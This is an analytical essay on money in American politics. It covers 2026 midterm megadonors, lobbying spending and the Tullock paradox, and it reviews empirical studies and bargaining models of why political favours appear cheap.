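By early October 2026, the 20 largest donors and donor groups had given $1.2 billion, an eighth of the money raised for the midterms, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026). Zdun and Schleifer (2026) report in *“Midterms”: quem são os megadoadores do ciclo eleitoral mais caro da história?* that a New York Times list from election day put the 20 largest donors' contributions at about $2 billion. That would be about 17 percent of the projected total. The two lists may define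 donors differently, and the later one includes the last weeks of the campaign.

The sources of candidates' support in close races have changed even more. In the 2026 Senate races, outside groups spent $2.37 billion, while the candidates raised $1.29 billion, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The largest of these groups concentrated on a few states, such as Ohio, Iowa and Michigan. The 25 largest individual donors to outside groups in House and Senate races gave them at least $1.03 billion. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, raised 96 percent of its money from donors who gave $1 million or more, CBS News reports.

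Most of the money still comes from individuals, as it did in 2003, but the 2003 picture of the size of their gifts no longer holds. Small donations can still make a $5,000 PAC cheque unimportant, but they can't easily replace the $50 million that a super PAC is ready to spend in one state. Republican candidates, who have fewer small donors, probably depend more on super PACs than Democrats do.

Donors who make large gifts are not necessarily seeking a profit. NationofChange's *How 300 billionaires poured $3 billion into the 2024 elections* (2026) gives an average of about $10 million for each billionaire donor. That is at most 1 percent of a billionaire's fortune, and for someone with $10 billion it is like $100 from a person with $100,000. But the main reason for thinking that donors in 2000 were not buying anything was that the average gift was small, and that reasoning doesn't apply to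 gifts of $10 million. Some of the new money also comes from industries with a lot to gain from regulation. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency has become prominent among the top 40 midterm donors since 2010, while labour has disappeared.

### Lobbying and the puzzle that remains

Lobbying is much harder to describe as consumption. Ansolabehere and colleagues themselves report that interest groups spent about $3 billion on it in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave through PACs. Bonica found that in 2009 and 2010 corporations spent at least $5.18 billion on federal lobbying and $246 million through their PACs, a ratio of 21 to 1. Companies pay lobbyists from their own funds, usually to work on laws and rules that affect their business. Any pleasure managers take in belonging to the Washington establishment can hardly explain why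 companies spend billions of dollars of shareholders' money on lobbying each year.

At the 2025 rate, lobbying makes up nearly half of the roughly $22 billion that elections and lobbying cost over two years. The consumption view can explain at most the other half, election spending, and probably less, because some large donors, executives and PACs want influence. It does help explain why millions of people give without any prospect of a return, and why election spending has followed income more closely than the size of government.

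The view that donors give for satisfaction does not explain why firms spend so little. If $9 billion of the $22 billion is consumption, only $13 billion is left to influence policy, which widens the gap between that spending and the value of the policies. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that firms spend little because the returns are not actually high. One reason they thought so was the role of small donors, but that reason is weaker now that a few people supply so much of the money. The other is their finding that contributions hardly affect how members of Congress vote.

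## The view that political money buys little

If money hardly changes what governments do, firms are right to spend little on politics. High average returns, such as the sugar industry's $26,000 for every dollar contributed, don't refute this view, because the return on an additional dollar can be far lower.

### Average and marginal returns

Suppose a firm spends X to get a policy worth V, and its chance of winning is X/(X + k), where k represents opposition and inertia in dollars. This is Tullock's lottery with k in place of the rivals' spending. If the firm spends k, its chance of winning is one half.

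Another dollar raises the chance by k/(X + k)², so the firm should go on spending until

V · k/(X + k)² = 1, which gives X = √(Vk) − k.

If V is $1 billion and k is $1 million, the best amount to spend is about $30.6 million. The table compares it with other amounts.

| Spending | Chance of winning | Average return per dollar | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | $500 | $250 |
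| $10 million | 91% | $91 | $8.26 |
| $30.6 million | 97% | $32 | $1.00 |
| $60 million | 98% | $16 | $0.27 |

At $30.6 million, the firm gets back an average of $32 for each dollar it has spent, but another dollar would bring in only $1. At $60 million, it would still average $16 per dollar but lose 73 cents on the last one. A high average return therefore doesn't prove that a firm would profit by spending more. At the most profitable level of spending, the average return is √(V/k), so it is higher when the opposition is weaker.

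This distinction alone does not explain why a firm would spend far less than $30.6 million. A firm that spent only $1 million on this policy would gain $250 from the next dollar, so it should spend more. In the sugar case, stopping at $192,000 would have been the best choice only if k had been about $7.

Low spending also makes sense when k is very large. If k is $990 million, the firm should spend about $5 million, which gives it a 0.5 percent chance of winning. That chance is worth barely more than it costs, even though the $1 billion policy is worth 200 times what the firm spends. If k is $1 billion or more, the firm should spend nothing. The view that political money buys little is the claim that k is large, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

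### Contributions and votes in Congress

Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. A typical article tested whether members who received more money from an interest were more likely to vote its way, controlling for factors such as party and ideology. In about three quarters of the estimates, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donors. The survey's counts add up to 472 estimates, of which 124 showed a statistically significant increase in support.

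If money had no effect, only about 12 of the 472 should have come out significant in the expected direction, so the actual number is still ten times what chance would produce. But, as with the sugar PACs, gifts to members who already agree with the donors make money look more effective than it is. If groups concentrate on undecided members instead, their money can look ineffective even when it works, because undecided members support them less often than allies do.

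The results also vary by subject. In two studies of farm votes, Stratmann found significant effects in 21 of 30 estimates, while Grenzke, who covered a range of issues, found them in 6 of 100. Few voters follow farm subsidies closely, so members may risk less by siding with donors on them.

To deal with these biases, Ansolabehere and colleagues did their own analysis, comparing the money House members received from corporate and labour PACs from 1978 to 1994 with their scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In each Congress, the Chamber picks 12 to 20 bills that matter to it and scores every member from 0 to 100 on how often they voted as it wanted. The table shows how the estimated effect of the money on the score shrinks as the comparison becomes stricter.

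| Comparison | $60,000 more from corporate PACs | $50,000 more from labour PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the same party in districts that vote alike | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Members of the same party from the same district | +0.4 points | −2.2 points |
| The same member at different times | +0.1 points | −0.7 points |

Replacing a Democrat with a Republican, by contrast, raised the score by more than 30 points. When Ansolabehere and colleagues compared the same legislator's scores over time, the effect of money was too small to distinguish from zero. Scores from five other organisations, including the AFL-CIO union federation and the League of Conservation Voters, gave similar results. They conclude that legislators vote almost entirely according to their own beliefs, their voters and their party.

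However, comparing each member's votes over time can detect the effect of contributions only when the contributions change. If a bank gives a member the same amount every year and the member always votes in the bank's favor, the comparison shows no effect, even if the money is securing those votes. Other researchers using this method got conflicting results. Bronars and Lott found significant effects in 5 of 50 estimates, while Stratmann found them in all six of his estimates from two votes on banking. The Chamber's scores also cover bills that the Chamber considers important, which parties and voters are likely to watch. The evidence that contributions seldom change votes is therefore good for prominent bills but much weaker for obscure ones.

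### Firms whose candidates barely won

Politicians can do companies favours that do not show up in their votes but might show up in share prices. If companies profit when a candidate they backed takes office, investors should bid up their shares when that candidate wins. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, compared companies whose candidate barely won with companies whose candidate barely lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

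Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes a study of nearly 150,000 contributions from corporate PACs to candidates in 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. When a company's candidate narrowly won, the company's share price rose by an average of 0.05 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Powerful committee chairs seldom face close races, so the researchers also followed betting odds in 119 Senate races. Share prices did not change significantly when a company's candidate became more likely to win. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers rule out an average effect above 0.3 percent of a company's value.

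Returns could still be enormous within that upper limit. The median company in the data is worth about $1 billion and gives $3,750 in an election cycle, divided among several races. A 0.3 percent increase in its value would be $3 million, or 800 times its contributions, and even 0.05 percent would be $500,000. To rule out a return of 10 to 1, the researchers would have to detect an effect as small as 0.004 percent. Their results show that contributions rarely buy anything important to a large company, but not that contributions are a poor investment.

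The comparison also leaves out favours that a company can get from whoever wins. A company that backed the loser can give to the winner after the election, and if that works, it loses very little from its candidate's narrow defeat.

Akey (2015), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found a much larger effect with a similar method. Akey used special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, because less political news from elsewhere affects share prices at those times. After close special elections, shares in companies that had backed the winner did 3 percent better than shares in companies that had backed the loser. A 2013 draft, covering 13 close elections and 97 companies, gave a range of 1.7 to 6.8 percent, depending on the statistical model. Special elections that were not close showed no such gap.

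For regular elections, the two studies nearly agree. In Akey's draft, the estimated gain is 0.07 to 0.08 percent for each narrow winner a company had backed, close to the 0.05 percent estimated by Fowler and colleagues and well below their upper limit. The studies conflict over special elections, where Akey's estimate of 3 percent is ten times that limit. That estimate is based on only thirteen elections, which is very few, especially since companies that back the same candidate may have other things in common that move their shares together. Akey also cites a study of close elections by Do and colleagues, which found that companies lost value when a politician with educational ties to their directors won.

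Even if the 3 percent figure is right, it doesn't measure the return on a contribution. A 3 percent gain would be worth $30 million to a $1 billion company, while the law limited a PAC's contributions to a candidate to $10,000 per election cycle. Akey accepts that a few thousand dollars could not plausibly buy that much and treats the contribution as a sign of a wider relationship that often includes lobbying.

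Investors seem to care more about lobbying than about campaign gifts. *Campaign Finance Regulations* reports that key rulings affecting hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving had no apparent effect on the firms' share prices. But when Congress tightened the rules on lobbying in 2007, shares in firms that lobbied did 0.7 percent worse than expected over three days and 1.4 percent worse over 21 days, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. Other news could account for part of the 21-day shortfall. The two findings are compatible, because lobbying may be valuable to firms even if campaign gifts are not.

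### Narrow votes and access to officials

Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski (2019), in *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, looked for influence in close House votes, where it should be most valuable. A few votes decide whether such a bill passes, and a group that wants it to pass has no reason to buy more votes than it needs. If groups buy votes this way, more bills should pass narrowly than fail narrowly, and members should receive more money around the time of those narrow passes.

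They found both patterns in House votes from 1990 to 2014. Members received more money in the weeks around a bill's vote if it barely passed than if it barely failed. The difference began before the vote, so donors were not simply rewarding a result. Most of the extra money went to members who voted yes. The pattern was clearest for bills likely to interest organised groups, and it did not appear in small gifts from individuals.

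Party leaders could also produce an excess of narrow wins by delaying bills they expect to lose. Matter and colleagues reply that this would not explain the donations. But leaders who expect a narrow win could ask friendly groups to support members who take a political risk by voting yes. The money would then go to members whose votes were already certain. The timing of donations is therefore not enough to support the claim that moneyed interests have "remarkably effective control" over contested bills.

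If groups bought pivotal votes, studies of individual members could easily miss it. Suppose they buy five votes on one bill in fifty. Those votes may decide the bill, but they are only five of the almost 22,000 that a House of 435 members casts on fifty bills, so the average effect of contributions would look like zero. Money may therefore rarely change votes, as Ansolabehere and colleagues argue, and still sometimes change the pivotal ones, as Matter and colleagues argue.

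Donors may also want access to legislators more than they want to change votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donating helps people get that access. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 congressional districts, the group found about a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns and agreed to meet their representative's office. It then requested the meetings, telling each office at random either that these people were donors or only that they were constituents.

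Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that donors would attend. Meetings with members of Congress themselves were 5.4 percentage points more likely. Shared ideology cannot explain the gap, as it might in studies of votes, because the same kinds of people asked for meetings whether or not the request mentioned donors. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that offices may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Meetings also may not change anyone's mind, so contributions could still have no effect on votes.

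The experiment does suggest one way influence could be cheap. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that the donors were not wealthy people the offices already knew. If an ordinary contribution is enough to get a meeting, a second one may add little. Giving could then have a high average return and a low marginal return, as in the formula.

Influence may also depend more on who gives than on how much they give. The economist Marco Battaglini and his co-authors studied what happened to congressional candidates after one of their top donors died. The candidates became less likely to win later elections, and those who did win moved closer to their party and worked on fewer areas of policy. The size of the donors' own gifts does not explain these effects. The effects were stronger when the donor was prominent and seem to come from donors' social and fundraising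 networks, so a well-connected donor can matter a great deal without spending much.

### Influence before a vote

Most proposals in Congress never reach a recorded vote. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) covers 538 energy policies in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, and the lobbying around them. The policies include tax credits for renewable energy and limits on mercury from power plants. Of the 538, 387 died before reaching the floor of either chamber.

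Policies can also move from one bill to another. Kang gives the example of a domestic energy bill that would have extended a tax credit for solar energy. The bill failed, but Congress later put the extension into the law that bailed out the financial industry. Anyone who followed only the energy bill would have recorded a defeat for the solar companies. In the data, 5 of the 445 bills became law, compared with 45 of the 538 policies.

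Companies can therefore gain from a sentence in a long bill that members pass for other reasons. Akey describes how John Thune, a former lobbyist for the DM&E railroad, narrowly won a Senate seat in 2004 with a contribution from the company. In his first year, he inserted a provision into a transport bill that let the railroad apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding, but a government body rejected the application because of the risk to taxpayers.

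Agencies write detailed rules without any vote in Congress, and companies try to influence those rules too, partly through the charities they fund. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimate that politically motivated corporate charity is worth 2.5 times what companies give through PACs. Studies that relate PAC money to recorded votes leave out much of what companies spend and much of what they want. These studies may be right about votes, but they don't show that political money as a whole buys little.

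### Small effects on valuable policies

Kang then estimated how much lobbying changed each policy's chances of becoming law. The model divides the large energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewable energy. Each coalition decides which policies to lobby on and how much to spend, in a contest similar to Tullock's lottery. Kang fitted the model to the coalitions' total spending, the policies they lobbied on, and the policies that became law.

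On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.054 percentage points. The effect is small partly because lobbying by supporters and opponents cancels out, but Kang finds very small effects even without opposition. The table shows the estimates for a single coalition supporting a policy that would otherwise have no chance.

| Spending in support | Increase in the policy's chance |
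|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 percentage points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 percentage points |
| $3 million | 0.050 percentage points |

Spending 3,000 times as much increases the effect only tenfold. Blocking a policy seems easier, since spending $3 million against a policy otherwise certain to pass would lower its chance of passing by about 1.2 percentage points. But that estimate is very imprecise, and opponents' advantage disappears in another version of the model.

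Even so, the coalitions earned an average net return of between 137 and 152 percent on their lobbying, because the policies were so valuable. The average policy was worth an estimated $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Raising the chance of an $802 million policy by 0.054 percentage points is worth about $430,000.

These figures show that weak influence can explain much of Tullock's puzzle. The average policy was worth 2,750 times what the coal coalition spent on it, but the coalition's estimated net gain was only $1.46 for each dollar spent. Almost all of the apparent gap comes from counting the policy's full value as a return on the spending.

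But we cannot use Kang's estimates to judge whether the coalitions should have spent more, because Kang assumed that they spent the right amount. Kang could see each coalition's total spending but not how it divided the money among policies. Kang therefore assumed that each coalition spent on a policy until an additional dollar would return only one dollar in benefits.

The assumption also accounts for much of the high average return. In the model, influence grows roughly with spending raised to the power of 0.29. A coalition that spends until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of benefits gets total benefits of about 3.5 times its spending (1/0.29), before counting the fixed cost of starting to lobby.

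The policy values are estimates from the same model. Kang checked them against 27 policies, most of them for renewable energy, for which Congress had specified a sum of money. Those sums averaged $736 million, close to the model's $770 million for policies that directly affected the renewable coalition. But a company may gain far less from a grant or loan than the sum in the law. If the policies were worth less to the coalitions than Kang estimates, lobbying must have been more effective to justify the same spending.

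Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a much larger effect for one important bill, the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. To estimate what each company stood to gain or lose, they used share prices and a market in which people bet on the bill's chances. Lobbying lowered those chances by 13 percentage points, according to emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, puts the average return on lobbying over the bill at more than 400 percent.

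Kang's average covers hundreds of mostly obscure policies, so it could be right even if lobbying had a large effect on one famous bill. But Kang's largest estimate for any policy was only 0.4 points, and the gap between that and Meng and Rode's 13 points probably also reflects their different methods. Meng and Rode measured the stakes more directly, which is a reason to trust their estimate for that bill, but it should not be applied to ordinary legislation.

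In both cases, the return was much higher than on an ordinary investment. Weak influence can therefore explain why firms spend so little compared with the full value of a policy, but not why the influence they do get is so cheap. Kang points out that returns this high imply lobbyists could charge their clients much more. The energy coalitions would have paid more than twice as much for the same influence, and it is still unclear why nobody charged them that much.

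## The view that favours are cheap because politicians bargain from weakness

The price of a favour depends on what the seller will accept and on who else is buying or selling. Its value to the buyer only sets an upper limit. The $2 shirt tariff is worth $90 million a year to the factories. Suppose a committee chair can get it through Congress, but expects that doing so would lose some votes at home, which would take $50,000 of advertising to win back. Any payment between $50,000 and $90 million leaves both sides better off. If a colleague could do the same favour, the chair can't ask for much more than $50,000. If importers are bidding to stop the tariff, the price rises towards what stopping it is worth to them.

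Tullock's contest shows how little a buyer needs to spend when nobody else is bidding. Suppose a firm wants a policy worth V and its opponents have already spent K dollars. The firm's best response is to spend √(VK) − K. This is the earlier formula for a firm facing inertia, with the opponents' spending in place of the inertia. The table gives the results for a policy worth $1 billion.

| Opponents spend | Firm's best spending | Firm's chance of winning |
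|---|---|---|
| $1 | $32,000 | 99.997% |
| $1 million | $30.6 million | 97% |
| $250 million | $250 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | Nothing | 0% |

The firm spends most when the two sides are evenly matched. It spends little if it has hardly any opposition, and nothing if the opposition is overwhelming. Low spending can therefore mean either that a firm wins easily or that it has given up.

Lobbying is harder in practice than the first row suggests. Kang estimated that an energy coalition with no organised opponents would raise a policy's chances by only 0.05 percentage points if it spent $3 million. A lack of rivals is therefore not enough to explain cheap influence, and most models of weak bargaining focus on why politicians accept so little.

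These models apply to campaign gifts and other benefits that politicians receive, not to lobbying fees, which go to lobbyists. Lobbyists charge less than their work is worth partly because one who asked for most of a client's gain could lose the client to another firm. This may be why nobody charged Kang's energy coalitions more.

### Legislators who undercut one another

Politicians were selling favours cheaply long before Tullock asked why. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, collected examples from two centuries of American politics. In the 1790s, Georgia legislators who had taken bribes sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, or about 1.4 cents an acre, and all but two of those involved lost their seats. Chicago aldermen in the 1890s took between $100 and $25,000 each for privileges worth many times more. In the 1980s, Congressman Mario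 Biaggi received Florida holidays worth $3,000 after helping to save a Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy.

One reason for such prices is that a bill needs only a majority. Suppose a lobbyist needs 51 votes in a legislature of 101, and voting yes would cost any member $10,000 worth of support at home. If a member asks for $50,000, the lobbyist can turn to one of the 50 members he doesn't need, who would still gain by accepting $40,000. The members undercut one another until the price is close to $10,000. The economist Tyler Cowen applied the same reasoning to whole coalitions in a 2006 blog post on the Tullock paradox. If one winning coalition demands too much from an interest group, another can offer the policy for less.

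*Lobbying and Legislative Bargaining* (Helpman and Persson, 1998) presents a formal model of lobbying and bargaining among legislators. When the model represents a congress like the American one, contributions are very small even though lobbying has a marked effect on policy, and the member who sets the agenda gets most of what he wants. Chamon and Kaplan object in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that models of this type predict no contributions at all for most candidates, including those certain to win. But House candidates who won easily between 1984 and 1990 received an average of $182,000, in 2010 dollars, from PACs that gave to both parties.

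Competition of this kind can't push the price below what the member loses by casting the vote. Rasmusen and Ramseyer show how it could go lower still if voters blame the whole legislature, or the whole party, for an unpopular law instead of following each member's record. Suppose each of the 101 members will lose $100,000 worth of support if the bill passes, however they vote. A member who expects it to pass anyway might as well take a dollar to vote yes. If all the members think this way, the bill passes for almost nothing and they lose $10.1 million worth of support between them.

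The members could also all refuse the lobbyist's offers because they expect the bill to fail. But suppose voting yes on a failed bill would cost each member only $10,000. If the bill is worth more than $510,000 to the lobbyist, he could profitably buy 51 votes at that price, so a general refusal would not be stable.

Voters do sometimes punish a whole party, as in 1974, when they cut the number of House Republicans by 48 after the Watergate scandal. Party leaders also often have votes to spare. After Congress approved the Gulf War in 1991, a Democratic congressman reported that ten more Democrats would have voted for it if necessary. The theory also suggests that dictators should charge more for favours than legislators do, since they have no colleagues to undercut them. Rasmusen and Ramseyer think Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines fits this pattern, but they did not test it systematically.

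### Paying only for the decisive vote

In Rasmusen and Ramseyer's model, the lobbyist may need the members to expect the bill to pass. In *Bribing Voters* (2004), Ernesto Dal Bó found an offer that works whatever they expect. The lobbyist promises full compensation only to a member whose vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome.

Suppose again that each of 101 members loses the equivalent of $100,000 if a bill passes and nothing if it fails. Buying 51 votes outright would cost $5.1 million. Instead, the buyer offers every member $1 for a yes vote, plus $100,000 if the bill passes by exactly 51 votes to 50. The table shows one member's gain or loss.

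| Other members voting yes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Bill fails: $0 | Bill fails: +$1 |
| Exactly 50 | Bill fails: $0 | Bill passes: −$100,000 + $100,001 = +$1 |
| More than 50 | Bill passes: −$100,000 | Bill passes: −$100,000 + $1 |

Each member is a dollar better off voting yes, whatever the others do, so the bill passes by 101 votes to 0. No vote is pivotal, so the buyer pays only $101 in total for a law that costs the members $10.1 million. He would make the offer even if the law were worth only $200 to him. Agreeing among themselves to vote no doesn't help the members, because each would gain a dollar by breaking the agreement.

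Dal Bó then worked out what would protect a legislature.

- If the bill needs a unanimous vote, every yes vote is pivotal, and the buyer has to pay all 101 members in full.
- If votes are secret, the buyer can't tell who voted yes, so he can only promise payments that depend on whether the bill passes. The cost goes back to about $5.1 million.
- If members can bind one another, for instance through a party that punishes anyone who votes yes, they can raise the price as high as they like.
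- If members can switch to a unanimity rule before they vote on the bill, the buyer has to fully compensate at least one of them to prevent the switch.

Voters can also raise the price by holding members responsible for their own votes. If voting yes loses a member support worth $10,000 at home whether or not the bill passes, the buyer has to cover that loss for every yes vote. He needs 52 yes votes, so that no single vote is pivotal, and pays about $520,000. This is much more than $101, but only about a tenth of what buying 51 votes outright would cost.

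There seem to be no documented cases of anyone making Dal Bó's offer to a legislature. An explicit promise of money for a vote is a bribe, and the $100,000 would be far above the legal limit on a PAC's gifts to a candidate. The members would also have to trust the buyer to keep a promise that no court would enforce. The offer is best read as an extreme case, showing how little legislators would need to be paid for votes they don't expect to change the outcome.

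In a later model, the buyer still gets part of the discount without making such a complicated offer. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) allows only simple payments for a yes vote, and assumes that members settle on whichever pattern of voting gives the bill the least chance of passing. Each member knows how much she dislikes the bill but not how much the others do. In the paper's example, a bill needs two votes out of three, and each member's dislike is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

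If the buyer pays only two members, he needs both votes and has to offer each of them 1, the most that either could lose. Suppose he pays all three instead, and each votes yes if her dislike is below some level v. A member's vote is then pivotal only if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2v(1 − v). A member whose dislike is exactly v therefore expects a yes vote to cost her

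v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v).

This peaks at 8/27, when v is 2/3. If the buyer offers slightly more than 8/27, no level of v below 1 can hold, and all three vote yes. The total cost is about 8/9, less than half the cost of buying two votes. In larger majority-rule legislatures, the cheapest plan is to pay at least about 50 percent more members than the bill needs. If members differ enough in how much they dislike the bill, paying all of them is cheapest. Buying extra votes therefore saves money under more realistic assumptions too, but the savings are far too small to explain a ratio of thousands to one.

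### Money held in reserve

An interest group can also influence a politician with money it never spends. Suppose a group offers a candidate $2,000 to support its policy and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. She cares about how much she can spend compared with her opponent. Agreeing puts her $2,000 ahead and refusing puts her $10,000 behind, a difference of $12,000. Chamon and Kaplan therefore conclude that the $2,000 offer has the same effect as a $12,000 offer without the threat.

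The group can use the same $10,000 to threaten many candidates at once, because it keeps the money if they all give in. Chamon and Kaplan tried to estimate how large such threats could be for the sugar industry. The industry gained about $1 billion from the sugar programme in 1998 and gave $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. Of its 17 PACs, 11 had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could legally give one candidate in a cycle. Together they could have threatened to give $110,000 to the opponent of any House member. Across all 435 seats, those threats add up to $48 million, 40 times what the industry's PACs gave to House candidates.

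Chamon and Kaplan say that counting these threats reduces the ratio of benefits to contributions from about a thousand to one to about ten to one, but their own figures imply a ratio of about 40 to one. Two years of benefits come to $2 billion, and gifts and threats together come to about $51 million.

The $48 million figure also assumes that members can't defy the industry's threat as a group. The 17 PACs had only $800,000 in reserve between them, enough to carry out the threat in seven races. If eight members had refused together, the industry could not have punished all of them in full. The threat therefore works only if each member expects few others to refuse.

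Chamon and Kaplan tested their theory on House races from 1984 to 1990. They treated a PAC as nonpartisan if it gave each party between 25 and 75 percent of its money, and expected such groups to care more about a particular policy than about who won. The theory predicts that these PACs never give to both candidates in a race, because they could save money by cutting both gifts equally without hurting either candidate's chances against the other. It also predicts that they give mainly to likely winners. Partisan PACs, which want to change who wins, should give mainly in close races.

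The data supported the first prediction. Gifts that cancelled each other out made up only 7.4 percent of nonpartisan money even in races where the winner got 51 percent of the vote or less, and 0.5 percent in lopsided races. Older models predict that nonpartisan groups would split their money equally in a very close race, so all of it would cancel out. The next table shows the average amounts candidates received, in 2010 dollars.

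| Candidates | From nonpartisan PACs | From partisan PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Winners with over 60% of the vote | $182,000 | $112,000 |
| Candidates with 40–60% | $133,000 | $161,000 |
| Candidates with 49–51% | $138,000 | $202,000 |

These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show that threats caused them. A PAC that only wanted access to members of Congress would also give to likely winners and ignore their opponents. Nonpartisan groups also gave an average of $266,000 per close race, counting both candidates, and $185,000 per lopsided one. Under the simplest version of the theory, they would give nothing in close races and rely on threats alone.

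Threats that work leave no record of spending, and groups have good reason not to put them in writing, so the best evidence comes from groups that carried out their threats. Tobacco PACs divided their money almost equally between the parties in 1990. After Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against the industry, the Democratic share fell to 21 percent by 1998, while the PACs' total giving nearly quadrupled. This looks like punishment, but tobacco companies may simply have wanted more Republicans in Congress. The two largest tobacco PACs still gave mainly to candidates who won easily and hardly needed the help, which counts against that second explanation.

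The theory predicts that lowering the legal limit on contributions can increase the amount a group contributes while reducing its influence. A lower limit weakens the group's threat to give to an opponent, so the group may have to start paying for support it used to get for free. If limits disappear, influence should rise, but large groups might spend less because the threat alone is enough. Super PACs with large reserves can make much bigger threats than any PAC in Chamon and Kaplan's data.

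### Payment in votes and jobs

Politicians may also accept little money from a group because it helps them in some other way. Campaign money is useful to them mainly because it wins votes, and some groups can supply votes directly. Bombardini and Trebbi (2007), in *Votes or Money?*, compared each industry's campaign contributions with the number of people it employed in each state and congressional district.

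Contributions rose with employment and then fell. A larger industry gains more from a favourable policy, so it has reason to pay more, but beyond a certain size its workers' votes start to replace its money. The largest employers in a district were almost never its largest contributors. Bombardini and Trebbi estimated from this pattern that a politician has to spend between $100 and $400 to win one more vote. Steven Levitt's earlier study of campaign spending, which used a different method, implies $130 to $390.

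Dennis DeConcini, a former Democratic senator from Arizona, said that a defence contractor might have given him $5,000, but that its 15,000 jobs in Arizona were a far greater reason to help. If helping the company won him the vote of one employee in ten, those 1,500 votes would be worth $150,000 to $600,000 at Bombardini and Trebbi's prices, or 30 to 120 times the gift. The retirees' organisation AARP makes no campaign contributions, yet in several surveys legislators named it as the most influential interest group in Washington.

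Bombardini and Trebbi find that the return on political investment is much lower when they count votes as well as money. But the votes, like the money they count as companies' political spending, cost the company nothing, so including them doesn't reduce its actual profit. Votes also can't explain why industries with few workers pay so little.

A company can use future jobs in the same way. Lawrence O'Brien, an aide to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that the National Football League put off deciding where to place new teams while up to a dozen places hoped for one. This gave members of Congress from those states reason to support the bills the league wanted. Dahm, Dur and Glazer (2012) turned this story into a model in *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy*.

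Suppose a tariff would cost each of 101 districts $10 million, and the company that wants it plans to build one factory, worth $5 million to the district that gets it. Sixty districts want the factory, and the company is more likely to choose one whose representative voted for the tariff. If the other 59 representatives vote yes, the tariff will pass whatever the sixtieth does. Her vote affects only her district's chance of getting the factory. Voting yes makes that chance one in 60, which is worth about $83,000, so she votes yes. The tariff passes, and the districts together lose $1.01 billion in return for a $5 million factory.

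This costs the company nothing, because it was going to build the factory anyway. It also doesn't need to make a binding promise, since a yes vote is a sign that the district would welcome the factory, and the company wants to build where it is welcome.

The result depends on members voting at the same time. If they voted in a fixed order, the first 50 supporters could safely vote yes, but each of the others would vote no, knowing that one more yes would pass the tariff. Dahm and colleagues point out that members of Congress can change their votes until the count closes, so voting there is effectively simultaneous. Even with simultaneous voting, the model has other stable outcomes in which the tariff fails. It also applies only to companies that can choose where to put something, such as a factory or a football team, so it doesn't cover sugar growers, who can't move their fields.

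### Governments that choose their battles

A government may give way to an interest group because it has more important fights to win. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry, 2024) models a government with a limited stock of political capital, such as cabinet jobs and committee seats, which it can use to win legislators' votes. Each interest group cares about one law. The government can fight a group in a Tullock contest, or concede the law in return for resources that help it win other fights.

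If the government can't make such deals and doesn't have enough capital to win everywhere, it spreads what it has across every fight. If it can make deals, it gives way on the least harmful laws until it is certain to win the remaining fights. The groups it still opposes then give up lobbying, like the firm in the last row of the earlier table. The groups it has made deals with don't need to lobby either, so there is very little lobbying left to observe.

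Langtry's main example is the health reform that President Obama signed in 2010. The administration dropped a plan to let Americans import cheaper medicines. In return, the drug industry agreed to contribute $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage, and its trade association was willing to spend $150 million on advertisements for the reform. Emails show that White House officials helped decide what the advertisements said and where they ran.

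This favour was expensive, and the $80 billion would not appear in any total of political spending. In the model, a group that would otherwise be certain to lose is willing to pay up to the full value of the policy. The model therefore explains why visible lobbying can be low, but not why favours would generally be cheap. It suggests that some groups pay much more than the lobbying and election figures show.

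### What politicians charge for harming the public

One well-known estimate suggests that favours should be very expensive. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, studied American trade barriers other than tariffs in 1983. They used a model in which the government tries to maximise

βW + (1 − β)C,

where W is the welfare of the whole population, C is the total of political contributions, and β is the weight the government gives to welfare. If β is 1, contributions have no effect. If it is one half, the government will accept a dollar of harm to the public for a dollar of contributions.

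They estimated β at about 0.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.97 to 0.99. The government would therefore want 0.98/0.02, or $49, for each dollar of harm, and the interval implies a range of about $32 to $99. Chamon and Kaplan give the figure as $98, which seems to be a misreading.

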